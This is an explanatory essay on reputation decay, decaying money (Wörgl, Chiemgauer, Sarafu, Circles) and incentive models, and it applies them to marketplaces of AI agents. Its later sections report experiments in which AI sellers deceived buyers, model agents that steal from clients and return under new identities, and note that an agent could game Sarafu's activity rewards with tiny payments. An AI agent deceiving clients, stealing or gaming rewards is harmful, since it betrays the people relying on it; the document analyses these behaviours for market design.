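The calculation agrees with a model that the economist Alan Kirman devised to explain why an ant colony with two identical food sources mostly uses one for a while and then suddenly switches to the other. In the model, ants sometimes recruit each other and sometimes switch sources spontaneously. *Schrödinger's ants* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) confirms that the colony's long-run split follows a Beta distribution. A balanced split is most likely if spontaneous switches outweigh recruitment. Otherwise, the colony spends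 long spells at one source. Replacing spontaneous switches with exploration, and recruitment with reputation, gives the distribution above.

Moran and colleagues also show that the time between switches depends only on how often ants change their minds spontaneously, not on how strongly they recruit each other. In a reputation market, the equivalent of spontaneous change is k × e. This explains why faster forgetting brings quicker turnover even though it increases concentration.

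Population genetics has a close parallel, in which two versions of a gene compete by chance and mutation corresponds to exploration. In the standard Wright–Fisher model, one version or the other usually dominates if mutation is below a critical rate. *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* finds that when a few parents have very many offspring and mutation is below the critical rate, the population switches at random between two states, each with a different version close to taking over. A market where a few huge contracts dominate everyone's record might behave similarly.

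Decay is more useful if the platform gives every agent a small permanent score. In *The Rescaled Pólya Urn*, Aletti and Crimaldi (2019) studied an urn where some balls stay forever and the balls added after each draw lose weight over time. The chance of drawing each colour keeps fluctuating, but the colour's long-run frequency among the draws settles at its share of the permanent balls. Without decay, that frequency settles at a random value, as in the ordinary urn.

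In this design, exploration comes from the permanent balls, and fading stops the other balls from reducing their share of the total weight to almost nothing. Suppose two agents each have 2.5 permanent balls and every job adds one more ball. If the added balls lose 1 per cent of their weight with each job, their total weight never gets much above 100, so the permanent balls keep about 5 per cent of the total. If the added balls never fade, the permanent balls' share falls to 0.05 per cent after 10,000 jobs.

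A permanent score also protects against forgetting too quickly. If k rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the permanent points' share of the weight rises from about 5 to 33 per cent, so e stays well above k and a balanced market remains the most likely outcome. The table above shows a greater danger because it holds exploration fixed. With permanent scores, the platform would again need a way to stop one principal from registering many agents and collecting a score for each.

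All these results assume that buyers choose in proportion to reputation, but many buyers, and perhaps most AI buyers, take the agent at the top of the list. According to *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017), the Pólya urn lies on the boundary between independent choices and a winner-take-all market. Slightly stronger feedback is enough to make the market winner-take-all. Memory also matters more when feedback is strong. In *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026), a simulation of opinions on a network, removing old draws had little effect when each draw added few balls, but a large effect when each added many.

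In *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model*, Hisakado and Mori (2014) compared the two kinds of buyer using a model of voters who saw only the last r votes. Some voters chose independently and the rest copied others. When the copiers voted in proportion to recent votes, the model matched Kirman's ant colony model. When they all followed the recent majority, the vote swung between the right and the wrong candidate, and it stayed with each one longer as r increased.

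If voters could see the entire history and enough of them were copiers, the vote could stay wrong permanently. In one simulation, half the voters were copiers, and the others chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. When voters saw the full history, the average share of correct votes stayed at about 60 per cent. When they saw only the last five votes, it levelled off at about 65 per cent. With the last 51, it reached about 80 per cent, the highest possible, but only after roughly 100,000 votes.

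The best half-life for reputation depends on how buyers choose. A long half-life works well when they choose in proportion to reputation. When most of them pick the leader, a long half-life can lock in an early mistake for a very long time, and a very short one loses information about who is better.

### When one agent is better

The same reasoning works when the agents differ in quality. Suppose that, between two agents with equal records, buyers favour the better one by a factor of 1 + s, where s is small. The average change in its share of the record with each job is then roughly:

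k × [s·x(1 − x) − e(x − 1/2)]

The expression in brackets has the same form as the equation for redistributed money, with the buyers' preference s in place of the gap in returns and exploration e in place of decay. If s is 5 per cent and k is small enough that chance has little effect, the better agent's share settles at about 91 per cent with 1 per cent exploration, 71 per cent with 5 per cent, and 62 per cent with 10 per cent. The weight k multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how quickly the share settles and how much it fluctuates, but not the level it settles at.

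Xu and Yun (2019), in *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, solved a related model in which a customer chooses repeatedly between service providers. Good experiences accumulate at a different rate for each provider and disappear from memory after a random time. The customer chooses in proportion to the experiences still in memory, and a minimum weight for every provider ensures some exploration. One of their examples has four providers with rates of 8, 6, 4 and 2. Their formulas give these long-run shares of choices:

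| | Provider 1 (best) | Provider 2 | Provider 3 | Provider 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forgetting, little exploration | 81% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Fast forgetting, little exploration | 37% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| Slow forgetting, much exploration | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

"Slow" here means that the customer makes many choices before memories fade. The best provider then gets nearly all of the customer's business, even if the second-best is almost as good. Fast forgetting reduces concentration by spreading choices roughly in line with quality. In the earlier table, it had the opposite effect on two equally good agents. The results differ because Xu and Yun's forgetful customer stays with one provider for a long time between choices. By the next choice, the customer remembers only the current provider, and is more likely to stay if that provider is good.

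The last row shows the danger of too much exploration. Once the minimum weight passes a threshold, the customer switches so often that no provider can build up a record, and quality stops mattering. A platform that wants to limit concentration without hiding merit has to keep exploration well below that threshold.

New entrants can be a powerful substitute for exploration. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) simulated researchers who either reused an existing AI benchmark or, occasionally, published a new one. The Herfindahl index fell below 0.2 once about one new benchmark appeared for every 10,000 arrivals. Penalising benchmarks for heavy use had a smaller effect. If markets for agents work the same way, easy entry for new agents could matter more than the decay rate.

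### Ageing the agent instead of its record

In all the reputation models discussed so far, an agent can win more work to replace points that have faded. Another kind of rule makes an agent less attractive as it gets older, however much work it does.

Researchers have studied this rule in growing networks, such as scientific papers that cite earlier papers. In the basic model, each new paper cites one existing paper, with a probability proportional to the number of links that paper already has. This gives early papers a large advantage. When the network reaches 10,000 papers, the first has about 100 links on average, while the 5,000th has between one and two. *Time-invariant degree growth in preferential attachment network models* (2020) says that the model needs ageing to reproduce how real papers gain citations.

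In *Evolution of reference networks with aging*, Dorogovtsev and Mendes multiplied each paper's appeal by τ^(−α), where τ is the paper's age and α sets the strength of ageing. The number of papers with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), so a larger γ means fewer heavily cited papers. Without ageing, γ is 3, and papers with 100 links are 1,000 times rarer than papers with 10. As α rises from 0 to 1, γ rises from 3 towards infinity. When α is above 1, heavily cited papers disappear and the network becomes something like a chain, in which new papers mostly cite recent ones.

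This rule reduces concentration without exploration or redistribution, because new citations do not reset a paper's age. It also depends on a constant supply of newcomers. If two agents of the same age compete only with each other, ageing affects both equally and their shares stay the same, as with equal decay of money. Like a fixed expiry date, the rule disadvantages old agents whether they lead through luck or better work.

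## What happened when money was made to decay?

Several currencies that lose value over time reportedly changed hands faster than ordinary money. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether they also made wealth more equal. The currencies were small, and people could spend them only in certain places, so it is hard to tell how much of the faster circulation came from decay. All the users were people, businesses and local groups, so any lesson for AI agents is an inference.

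### Gesell's argument

The modern idea of decaying money comes from Silvio Gesell (1862–1930), a German businessman who worked in Argentina during the severe depression of the 1890s. He argued that people with money have more bargaining power than people with goods to sell. A farmer has to sell apples before they rot, but a buyer with gold can wait, because gold keeps its value and costs little to store. The buyer can hold out for a lower price, or lend the gold only to someone who pays interest. In a depression, many people with money wait at once because they expect prices to fall, so goods go unsold and workers lose their jobs.

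Gesell wanted money to spoil like goods, so that it "rots like potatoes, rusts like iron, evaporates like ether". He proposed that it lose 0.1 per cent of its value a week, or about 5 per cent a year. This charge for holding money is called demurrage. People could avoid it by putting their money in a bank, which would then have to pay the charge and so would be keen to lend the money out. Gesell expected this to push interest rates down until borrowers paid only for risk and administration.

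If he was right, decay would slow the growth of large fortunes by removing the interest they earn. By contrast, an equal percentage loss on all wealth leaves each person's share of wealth unchanged unless somebody redistributes the proceeds.

An issuer in Gesell's time could not reduce the value of a banknote in somebody's pocket, a problem solved by a kind of paper money called stamp scrip. Each note had a row of printed boxes, typically one for each month. At the start of the month, whoever held the note had to buy a stamp, often for 1 per cent of the note's face value, and stick it in the next box. Shops accepted notes at face value, minus the cost of any missing stamps. Holders therefore had a reason to spend their notes before the next stamp was due.

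### The Wära and the Wörgl experiment

Two of Gesell's followers, Hans Timm and Helmut Rödiger, tested a stamped currency called the Wära in Germany in 1926 and set up an agency to issue it in 1929. One Wära was worth one Reichsmark and lost 1 per cent of its value a month. By 1931 more than 1,000 businesses had joined.

The best-known user was Max Hebecker, who had bought a bankrupt coal mine in the Bavarian village of Schwanenkirchen. Banks refused to finance it, so he took a loan of 50,000 Reichsmarks, mostly in Wära. He reopened the mine in 1931 with 45 workers, later 60, and paid two thirds of their wages in Wära. Local people distrusted the notes at first, so Hebecker opened his own shop and stocked it with goods from firms that accepted them. In October 1931 the finance ministry banned the currency, and he had to dismiss most of the workers. The mine's recovery is weak evidence about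 the effects of decay, because a loan in any money that local shops accepted might have reopened it.

The mine inspired Michael Unterguggenberger, the mayor of Wörgl, an Austrian town of about 4,300 people. In July 1932 about 350 of them were out of work, and residents owed the town 118,000 schillings in unpaid taxes. The town printed 32,000 schillings' worth of "labour certificates". Each certificate needed a monthly stamp that cost 1 per cent of its value. The town used the certificates to pay part of its employees' wages and all the wages on a public works programme. Residents could spend them in local shops, pay local taxes with them, or exchange them for ordinary schillings for a 2 per cent fee.

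The results made the town famous. *A sustainable miracle* (Jeremy September, 2026) lists the usual claims: the town rebuilt roads, put up street lights and built a bridge and a ski jump, residents paid off about two thirds of the overdue taxes, and unemployment fell by 25 per cent while it rose by 19 per cent in Austria as a whole. Thomas Wendel later included layoffs during 1933 and put the fall in unemployment at 11 to 16 per cent.

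The certificates moved quickly, passing through the town treasury about 36 times a year on average. Some people paid taxes in advance to avoid the next stamp, which is good evidence that the charge changed behaviour.

But the charge itself moved very little money. The town earned only 679 schillings from stamps during the whole experiment, compared with roughly 100,000 schillings spent on public works. The figure is plausible, because an average of about 5,500 schillings was in circulation, and 1 per cent a month comes to about 740 schillings over 13 and a half months. The certificates were also a small part of the town's money, at about 1.3 schillings per resident, while Austria had 159 schillings of ordinary money per person. Even if the stamps had made everyone's holdings of certificates equal, the distribution of wealth in Wörgl would hardly have changed.

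Historians and critics have three main doubts about the experiment:

- **Unpaid taxes:** Alfred Hornung, a critic at the time, argued that the certificates circulated mainly because residents had old tax bills to pay. At the reported pace, these bills would have run out in the second year. American towns in the 1930s also issued notes that people could use to pay taxes. Those notes paid interest instead of decaying, and they still did better than notes that could not pay taxes.
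- **Redemptions:** One contemporary account says that people exchanged 34,500 schillings' worth of certificates for ordinary money in nine months. At that rate, they cashed in the equivalent of the average circulation about every six weeks. September prefers a figure of 66,300 schillings, which assumes that all 1,326 schillings of fee income came from the 2 per cent charge. Hornung's accounts, however, combine that income with sales of notes to collectors, so the higher figure may be too high.
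- **Missing records:** Some of the town's accounts disappeared in the Second World War, and the records of daily exchanges were destroyed in the 1960s.

The experiment ended because the Austrian central bank wanted to protect its monopoly on issuing money. The district authority banned the certificates in January 1933, but the town appealed and carried on. A neighbouring town had already joined, and in June Unterguggenberger presented the scheme to 170 other mayors. The government then threatened to send in the police, and the town withdrew the certificates by mid-September. In November the administrative court upheld the ban without considering whether the scheme had worked. The town dismissed 80 relief workers that autumn, although this reflects the end of the whole programme and not just the stamps.

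The idea also spread to the United States, where Irving Fisher wrote in *Stamp Scrip* (1933) that it might "sweep this country". American notes typically lost 2 per cent a week, 20 times Gesell's rate. After a year, the stamps had paid for the entire note, so the charge mainly raised money for towns. Most schemes closed within a year. The Swiss WIR network, a business credit system also inspired by Gesell's ideas, had formally given up decaying money by 1952 and still operates.

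### The Chiemgauer

The Chiemgauer has lasted much longer than Wörgl's certificates. Christian Gelleri, a teacher in the Bavarian town of Prien am Chiemsee, started it with six students in 2003. One Chiemgauer costs one euro. It lost 2 per cent of its value a quarter until 2015, and it now loses 6 per cent a year after a grace period of 90 days. Businesses can change it back into euros for a fee of 5 per cent, but consumers cannot.

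The next table shows its velocity, the number of times an average unit is spent in a year. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiemgauer in circulation | 119,000 | 495,000 | 695,000 | 787,000 |
| Yearly turnover (millions) | 1.27 | 5.00 | 7.43 | 7.61 |
| Velocity of the Chiemgauer | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Velocity as a multiple of the euro's | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
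| Implied velocity of the euro | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

(Turnover divided by circulation gives about 10 in each year, so the published velocity probably leaves out some payments.)

The Chiemgauer circulated two to three times as fast as the euro. Its velocity fell by a third between 2006 and 2015, although the charge for holding it stayed at about 8 per cent a year. Its lead over the euro grew only because the euro slowed even more.

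The comparison also exaggerates the effect of decay. People keep their savings in euros and buy Chiemgauer to spend in local shops, so the Chiemgauer would probably circulate faster than the euro even without a charge. A fairer test would compare it with a similar local currency that does not decay.

The Chiemgauer remains small. In January 2022 it had 3,766 users, including 416 businesses, and about 1.08 million were in circulation. Unlike Wörgl's certificates, it cannot be used to pay taxes, and German law requires employers to pay wages in euros.

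### Sarafu: decay with equal rewards

Sarafu, a digital currency in Kenya, combined decay with equal payments to active users, which in theory should narrow gaps in wealth. One Sarafu is worth roughly one Kenyan shilling, and people use it through a simple phone menu.

Mattsson, Criscione and Ruddick (2022) published the records of about 55,000 accounts from January 2020 to June 2021 in *Sarafu Community Inclusion Currency 2020–2021*. From February 2021, the non-profit foundation that runs the currency took 2 per cent of every balance each month. It also paid 30 Sarafu a week to every user who had made at least one transaction in the past week.

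The weekly reward added up to about 130 Sarafu a month, which equals the 2 per cent monthly charge on a balance of 6,500. Leaving trade aside, active users with smaller balances gained from the two rules together, and those with larger balances lost. Inactive users paid the charge and received no reward.

The foundation, Grassroots Economics, has also described a version in which the charge funds the rewards. Suppose ten users have 1,000 Sarafu each and only two trade that month. The charge raises 200 Sarafu, and the two active users receive 100 each. Ignoring what they paid each other, they end up with 1,080 each, and the other eight have 980 each. A single transaction counts as activity, so an AI agent could qualify by scheduling a tiny payment every week.

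About 56 per cent of all Sarafu effectively did not circulate over the whole period, while the rest changed hands about 0.7 times a week. These figures cannot show whether decay reduced hoarding, because the regular monthly charge applied only in the last four and a half months.

### Circles: a ceiling on issued money

Circles is a blockchain currency in which every person issues their own tokens, known as CRC. Under the rules in Köppelmann, Boes and Ernst's *Circles*, each person can create one CRC an hour, and all balances lose 7 per cent a year. People who do not claim their new tokens within two weeks lose the right to them. Gnosis' *Circles V2*, which describes the version launched in October 2024, gives the same rates.

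The software applies the yearly loss in daily steps. Each day it multiplies every balance by 0.93^(1/365.25), or about 0.9998013, so a balance loses about 0.0199 per cent a day. Someone who claims every token receives 24 CRC a day. If that person neither spends nor earns anything, the balance B stops changing when the daily loss equals the daily issuance:

0.00019867 × B = 24

B ≈ 120,804 CRC

Balances approach this level whatever their starting value, as reputation points do when earned at a steady rate. The table follows two people who claim all their tokens and make no other transactions.

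| | Now | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with nothing | 0 | 62,000 | 107,000 | 120,400 |
| Starts with 500,000 CRC | 500,000 | 304,000 | 164,000 | 121,900 |

The gap to the ceiling halves about every nine and a half years. Köppelmann and colleagues chose 7 per cent partly so that a person would come close to the ceiling within a lifetime of about 80 years. The rate is also close to the long-run growth of the US money supply.

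The equal issuance closes the gap. According to Circles, the tokens that decay removes cease to exist. Köppelmann and colleagues point out that the system would work the same way if balances never shrank and the hourly issuance grew instead. Older tokens would then make up a shrinking share of the total. To match a 7 per cent loss, issuance would have to grow by about 7.5 per cent a year.

The ceiling does not apply to people who earn CRC through trade. Someone who receives 2,400 CRC a day more than they spend would approach a balance of about 12 million CRC, 100 times the ceiling. Equal issuance may also have a fairly weak effect. Köppelmann and colleagues estimate that it would cover about 9 per cent of an average user's spending in the long run, if the number of users grew by 2 per cent a year and each token changed hands about once a year.

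Circles' rules allow AI agents to hold and spend CRC, but agents are supposed to use organisation accounts, which cannot create any. If everyone followed this rule, an agent's balance would shrink while people received all the new money, so purchasing power would slowly shift from agents to people. But agents are hard to tell from people, because anyone can open an account without identification. Circles relies on users to decide whose tokens they trust. If Alice opens a fake account that only she trusts, its extra tokens do not increase what she can spend elsewhere.

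### Did holdings become more equal?

Research on these currencies has focused on jobs, tax payments and circulation. For example, *Network Effects on Community Currency Systems* (Criscione, 2025) examines how money returned to its earlier users in Sarafu and in a Circles pilot in Berlin. No published study seems to report a Gini coefficient or top share before and after decay began.

Faster circulation does not show that money has become less concentrated. If customers spend their money sooner and most of it goes to one large shop, both velocity and concentration rise.

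The digital currencies' records would allow a proper test. The Sarafu records include every transaction, so researchers could reconstruct each account's balance before and after February 2021. They would have to separate the effect of the charge from other changes, such as the new rewards and the removal of many inactive users' balances in October 2020. They would also have to allow for accounts shared by groups, often of 15 to 30 members. For Circles, Gnosis keeps daily balances and supplies a sample query that lists the largest holdings.

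### Keynes's objection

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the idea behind stamped money was sound, but in his General Theory of 1936 he saw a serious gap in it. People value money because they can easily spend it or save it, and other assets share this advantage to a lesser degree. If banknotes lost value, people would switch to bank deposits, short-term loans, foreign money, jewellery or gold.

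People could also try to escape the charge on money by buying land and living off the rent. Gesell had already planned for this: he wanted the state to buy all land from its owners and lease it to the highest bidders. Keynes accepted that this would work for land, but it would not stop people from holding gold or foreign money instead.

Wörgl offers some support for Keynes. A town official recalled that employees took their certificates straight downstairs to the bank and exchanged them for schillings. The exchange fee was 2 per cent and the stamp cost 1 per cent a month, so exchanging made sense for anyone who planned to keep the money for more than two months. Exchanging Chiemgauer is less attractive. The fee is 5 per cent, while a business that keeps its Chiemgauer pays nothing for about three months and then 0.5 per cent a month, so it would have to hold them for about 13 months before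 the charge matched the fee. This may help explain why 54 per cent of participating businesses never change any back.

The economist Ahmed Anwar has argued that Keynes's objection conflicts with Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People who have both kinds of money will spend the decaying kind first and save the other, so the decaying money will keep circulating. There were signs of this in Wörgl, where residents paid 90 per cent of their overdue taxes in certificates.

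This defence is reasonable if the aim is to stimulate trade, but not if the aim is to prevent concentration, because the wealthy can spend the decaying money and accumulate other assets. To prevent concentration, decay would have to cover every asset that people can easily use to store wealth.

### What this implies for expiring credits

A platform could give AI agents computing credits that decay or expire if unused. Such credits avoid much of Keynes's objection if agents cannot transfer them or exchange them for money, because the platform is then the only source of credits and no other asset can replace them.

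Suppose an agent receives 1,000 credits a day. If it never spent them, it would have 365,000 after a year. If its balance instead lost 5 per cent a day, it could never save more than 20,000. If each credit expired 30 days after issue, the limit would be 30,000. Either rule would stop the agent from saving up for one very large burst of computing, unless its principal ran many agents and combined their budgets.

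Expiry can also encourage waste. An agent with credits that are about to expire has a reason to spend them on almost anything, much as some residents of Wörgl paid their taxes early. Gradual decay creates a weaker incentive, because an agent that waits one more day loses 5 per cent of its credits instead of all of them.

A charge on balances would do much less to limit an agent that earns and spends quickly. Suppose an agent takes in 1 million credits a day and spends each one an hour later. Its average balance is about 42,000 credits, so a charge of 7 per cent a year would cost it about 3,000 credits on a yearly turnover of 365 million. Gesell wanted money to move faster, but an agent that spends its money faster loses less of it to decay. Decay could therefore limit an agent's reserves without limiting its share of the market.

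The rule would have even less effect if agents could buy credits with ordinary money, because they could keep their savings in money and buy credits only when they needed them.

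## What happens to behaviour when reputation fades?

In theory, a fading reputation gives an established agent a reason to keep working well, because its old successes stop protecting it. But fading also weakens the penalty for cheating, because bad reviews disappear too. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how long reviews last and how easily an agent can start again under a new name. In experiments, AI sellers often deceived buyers even when their ratings were permanent. Those experiments were not designed to compare permanent ratings with fading ones, so the case for fading is mostly theoretical.

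### How to compute a fading score

Suppose an agent does 100 good jobs, and clients rate each one 100. Then its work turns bad, and every later rating is 0. A lifetime average counts all ratings equally, so after n bad jobs it is 100 × 100 / (100 + n). Exponential weighting instead applies the step-by-step decay rule described earlier to the score:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × latest rating

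If λ is 0.1, the first bad job lowers the score from 100 to 90 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0), and the second lowers it to 81. A simpler method is a window, which averages only the latest ratings, here the last 20.

| Bad jobs so far | Lifetime average | Exponential weighting, λ = 0.1 | Window of 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 90 | 95 |
| 5 | 95 | 59 | 75 |
| 10 | 91 | 35 | 50 |
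| 20 | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent starts with 100 good jobs, it takes 100 bad ones to bring its lifetime average down to 50, and if it starts with 1,000 good jobs, it takes 1,000. The exponentially weighted score drops below 50 after seven bad jobs, however long the agent's history.

The agent also regains its reputation faster when scores fade. If its work recovers after 20 bad jobs, the agent needs 80 good jobs to bring a lifetime average back to 90, but only 21 under exponential weighting and 18 with the window.

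An exponentially weighted score is noisier, however, than a lifetime average. If a reliable agent does 95 per cent of its jobs well, its weighted score typically differs from 95 by about 5 points, while a lifetime average over 1,000 jobs differs by about 0.7. A score of 88 may therefore belong to a good agent that had bad luck. A smaller λ makes the score steadier but slower to reflect a decline in the agent's work.

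### Why a long record stops motivating

The economist Bengt Holmström used a model of careers to show why people may work less as their record grows. A worker's output depends on effort, ability and chance. Employers see only the output, and they pay in advance for what they expect. Early on, one good result greatly raises their opinion of the worker's ability, so effort brings higher pay later. Once they know the worker's ability, another good result changes their opinion little, and effort falls. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the model and finds that its results are qualitatively unchanged. For an AI agent, effort could mean running a more expensive model or checking the work twice.

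Hörner and Lambert (2020), in *Motivational Ratings*, give a simple version of the model, in which effort in period t is the sum, over every later period k, of:

δ^(k − t) / (k − 1 + 1/u)

Here δ is how much the worker values income one period later relative to income now, and u is how uncertain employers are about ability at the start relative to how much chance affects output. The denominator grows with the number of past results because each result has less weight when there are more of them. If δ is 0.9, u is 1 and the career has no end, effort is 1.56 in the first period, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.08 in the hundredth. The efficient level is 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it produced.

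Now suppose employers see only the last K results. Each result has a weight of 1/(K + 1/u) and affects pay for the next K periods. Once the worker has done K jobs, effort no longer falls:

effort = (δ + δ² + … + δ^K) / (K + 1/u)

The table treats each job as one period and keeps u at 1.

| What employers see | Effort of an impatient worker (δ = 0.9) | Effort of a patient worker (δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
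| Last job | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Last 4 jobs | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Last 14 jobs | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Last 100 jobs | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Everything, after 1,000 jobs | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Workers have little motivation when their record is very short, because employers cannot tell much from one or two results, or when it is very long, because each result hardly matters. The best record length is the last four jobs for the impatient worker and about the last 14 for the patient one. Newcomers also benefit from a 14-job limit, because after 14 jobs they have as full a record as anyone else.

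A busy AI agent would resemble the patient worker, since its next job may be only seconds away. The best window for it would therefore contain more jobs but cover less time. If a marketplace set one half-life in days for all its agents, that half-life would probably be wrong for most of them.

Hörner and Lambert derive the rating that produces the most effort. It combines the rater's best estimate of the worker's present ability with a second part that discounts past results at the worker's own discount rate. Past results should therefore count for longer the more patient the worker is.

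Under exponential weighting, how much a bad rating matters to an agent depends on its patience. If the newest rating has a weight λ of 0.1, one rating of 0 instead of 100 leaves the score 10 points lower at first, then 9 points lower, then 8.1, and so on. If λ is 0.01, the score is only 1 point lower at first, but the loss lasts about ten times as long. Added up over time, the loss is 100 points in both cases, but an agent that cares little about the future will mind the quick loss more.

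In some cases, the rating that produces the most effort even counts old successes against the worker. This happens when ability changes slowly and the worker is impatient. The rating then compares recent results with earlier ones, much as a company may judge a manager against last year's sales, and it predicts quality less accurately than a rating designed for prediction. Hörner and Lambert also limit their analysis to ratings that assess one worker, and exclude rankings and ratings that mainly match buyers with products. A marketplace that lists agents in order of score both ranks them and helps match them with buyers, so the formula would not transfer directly.

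### Why a reputation for honesty wears out

A similar problem affects honesty. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives an example of a seller that earns 2 by serving a trusting client honestly and 3 by cheating one. If the client does not trust it, the seller earns only 0 or 1. Clients see imperfect signs of what the seller did, and they think the seller might be one that never cheats.

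The paper proves that an ordinary seller cannot keep this reputation forever. After enough good results, one more result barely changes clients' beliefs, so the seller loses almost nothing by lapsing once. But the seller has the same reason to lapse repeatedly, and clients eventually learn what kind of seller it is. A reputation can be permanent if clients see exactly what the seller did, because a single lapse would then expose the seller.

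The result does not establish how long this takes. Earlier work showed that a patient seller can earn nearly as much from its reputation as one that is really committed to honesty, so the reputation may work well for a long time before it collapses.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if new uncertainty about the seller keeps arising, for example because the seller may change. Fading could create some of that uncertainty by removing old evidence, although they do not test this. AI agents already change whenever their principals install a newer model under the same account. The old reviews then describe the previous model, which is a good reason to discount them even if doing so does not make the agent more honest.

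### How fading can reward cheating

Reputation deters cheating because cheaters lose something valuable. When reputation fades, a good record is worth less because it would soon disappear anyway, and a bad record hurts for less time.

A bad review that lasts long enough to deter minor cheating can still disappear far too soon to deter a large theft. Suppose a seller gains 20 credits by cheating once, then earns 3 credits less on every job until the bad review disappears. If the review lasts for five jobs, the seller loses only 15 credits, so it makes a profit and can cheat again once the review is gone. If the review lasts for seven jobs, the seller loses 21 credits and cheating is no longer profitable. But a fraud worth 2,000 credits would still be profitable unless the review lasted for at least 667 jobs.

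*Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz) studies a market in which buyers see only a seller's last K actions. In this model, an opportunistic seller repeatedly behaves well until its record is clean and then exploits the trust it has gained. Buyers may trust it more and more during the good phase, even if they can see that it has cheated, because they expect it to wait until its record is worth exploiting. Their purchases help to clean the record, and the seller then cheats a later buyer who sees only good behaviour.

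Together, the two arguments imply that the window must be short enough that the latest job still matters, and long enough that an agent loses more by waiting out a bad review than it gains by cheating. When the possible gain from cheating is large, there may be no window that satisfies both conditions.

### Agents that can abandon their identity

A bad record deters an agent only if the agent has to keep it. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that can steal from its clients and then return with a new identity. The model tracks how good the agent's ratings are (F) separately from how much recent evidence supports them (M). Both run from 0 to 1, and new information updates F with weight λ and M with weight ρ. In their simulations, demand for the agent's work (v) is √(F × M), so an agent with excellent ratings but little evidence (F = 0.9, M = 0.1) gets the same amount of work as one with 0.3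 for both.

In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money clients have entrusted to it. In the standard simulation, the fee is 6 per cent of the value of the work, while theft yields 70 per cent. A thief pays 0.05 and starts again with F and M at 0.01.

The condition for cheating is easiest to see when λ and ρ are almost zero, so that reputations hardly move. Let β be the value of income one period later compared with income now, and set it at 0.9. Ignoring spending on quality, the two choices are then worth:

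- Honest work forever: 0.06v / (1 − 0.9) = 0.6v
- Theft, then honest work under the new identity: 0.7v − 0.05 + 0.0054

An agent gains more by stealing than by staying honest if its reputation v is above about 0.45. A newcomer with v = 0.2 stays honest, but an established agent with v = 0.8 steals because clients have entrusted it with more. In general, when there is no deposit to lose, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if the share the agent can steal is larger than the fee divided by (1 − β). If β is 0.95, that threshold rises to 1.2, and an agent can't steal a share larger than 1. Theft is then never worthwhile, and established agents would lose the most by it.

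Market concentration is a serious concern because a company may be honest while it is growing and become dangerous only once it leads. Decay that kept leaders smaller would reduce how much they could steal at once, but it would also reduce the future income that keeps them honest.

The speed of updating has different effects depending on what happens after a theft:

- If the thief takes a new identity, fast updating helps it return. Under the simulation's rule for M, the amount of evidence grows from 0.01 to 0.5 in 23 periods if ρ is 0.1, but takes about 225 if ρ is 0.01.
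- If the thief keeps its old identity, fast updating hurts it sooner. One rating of zero takes F from 0.9 to 0.81 if λ is 0.1, and only to 0.891 if λ is 0.01.

Gatta and colleagues find that theft is generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent has to start from nothing than when it keeps its old record with one bad rating added. A marketplace that has proof of theft should therefore wipe the agent's whole reputation immediately rather than wait for its average rating to fall. Gatta and colleagues also tried update rates from 0.001 to 0.2, but do not quantify how the speed of fading changes the share of situations in which theft is profitable.

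Their model also supports Holmström's point about effort. If λ is zero, no job can change F, so even an honest agent has no reason to put effort into quality. Very slow fading may keep agents from stealing while encouraging them to do mediocre work.

The paper's main remedy is a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. In the example with β at 0.9, suppose the agent has to deposit 10 per cent of the value of its work, at a cost of 3 per cent of the deposit per period. Honest work is then worth 0.57v, and theft about 0.6v − 0.045. Theft would be worth more than honest work only if v were above about 1.5, and v cannot exceed 1. The deposit works from the first day and does not fade, so it can deter large one-off thefts that a short record cannot.

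Stakes also make honest work less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues prove that honest agents respond by spending the same or less on quality. Stakes favour agents that already have money, which matters if the aim is to help newcomers. All these results assume that clients or the platform notice every theft. Poor work by an AI agent, such as a subtle mistake in a translated contract, may be much harder to notice than theft.

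### Should bad reviews last longer than good ones?

The formulas so far treat good and bad ratings equally. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, argue that good records should disappear quickly and bad ones should last.

In their model, each seller is either good or bad at any moment and switches between the two at random. Suppose a good seller's work is worth 2 to a buyer, a bad seller's work is worth nothing, and every job costs the seller 1. If 40 per cent of sellers are good, work from an unknown seller is worth 0.8 on average, so nobody will pay enough to cover the cost.

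Permanent records eventually destroy this market, even if buyers know everything about the sellers at the start. Every good seller turns bad at some point and gets a bad review. After that, the chance that it has become good again rises towards 40 per cent but never exceeds it, so no buyer hires it again.

Deleting good reviews quickly prevents the collapse, provided that bad ones last long enough. Proven good sellers then look the same as sellers with no record, while bad sellers remain identifiable for a long time. This raises the average quality of sellers without a record, so buyers become willing to try them and newcomers get work. Bad reviews must still expire eventually so that sellers who have improved can return.

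This is the clearest theoretical case that limited records help newcomers, but it comes with conditions. Sellers in the basic model cannot choose how hard they work. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that the same policies still work when sellers can choose their effort, though possibly in a narrower range of markets. They also note that Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi reached the opposite conclusion about credit, that lenders should forget defaults and remember successful repayments forever. Elul and Gottardi's model is about giving borrowers a reason to make an effort, while Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's is about getting buyers to try sellers they know little about.

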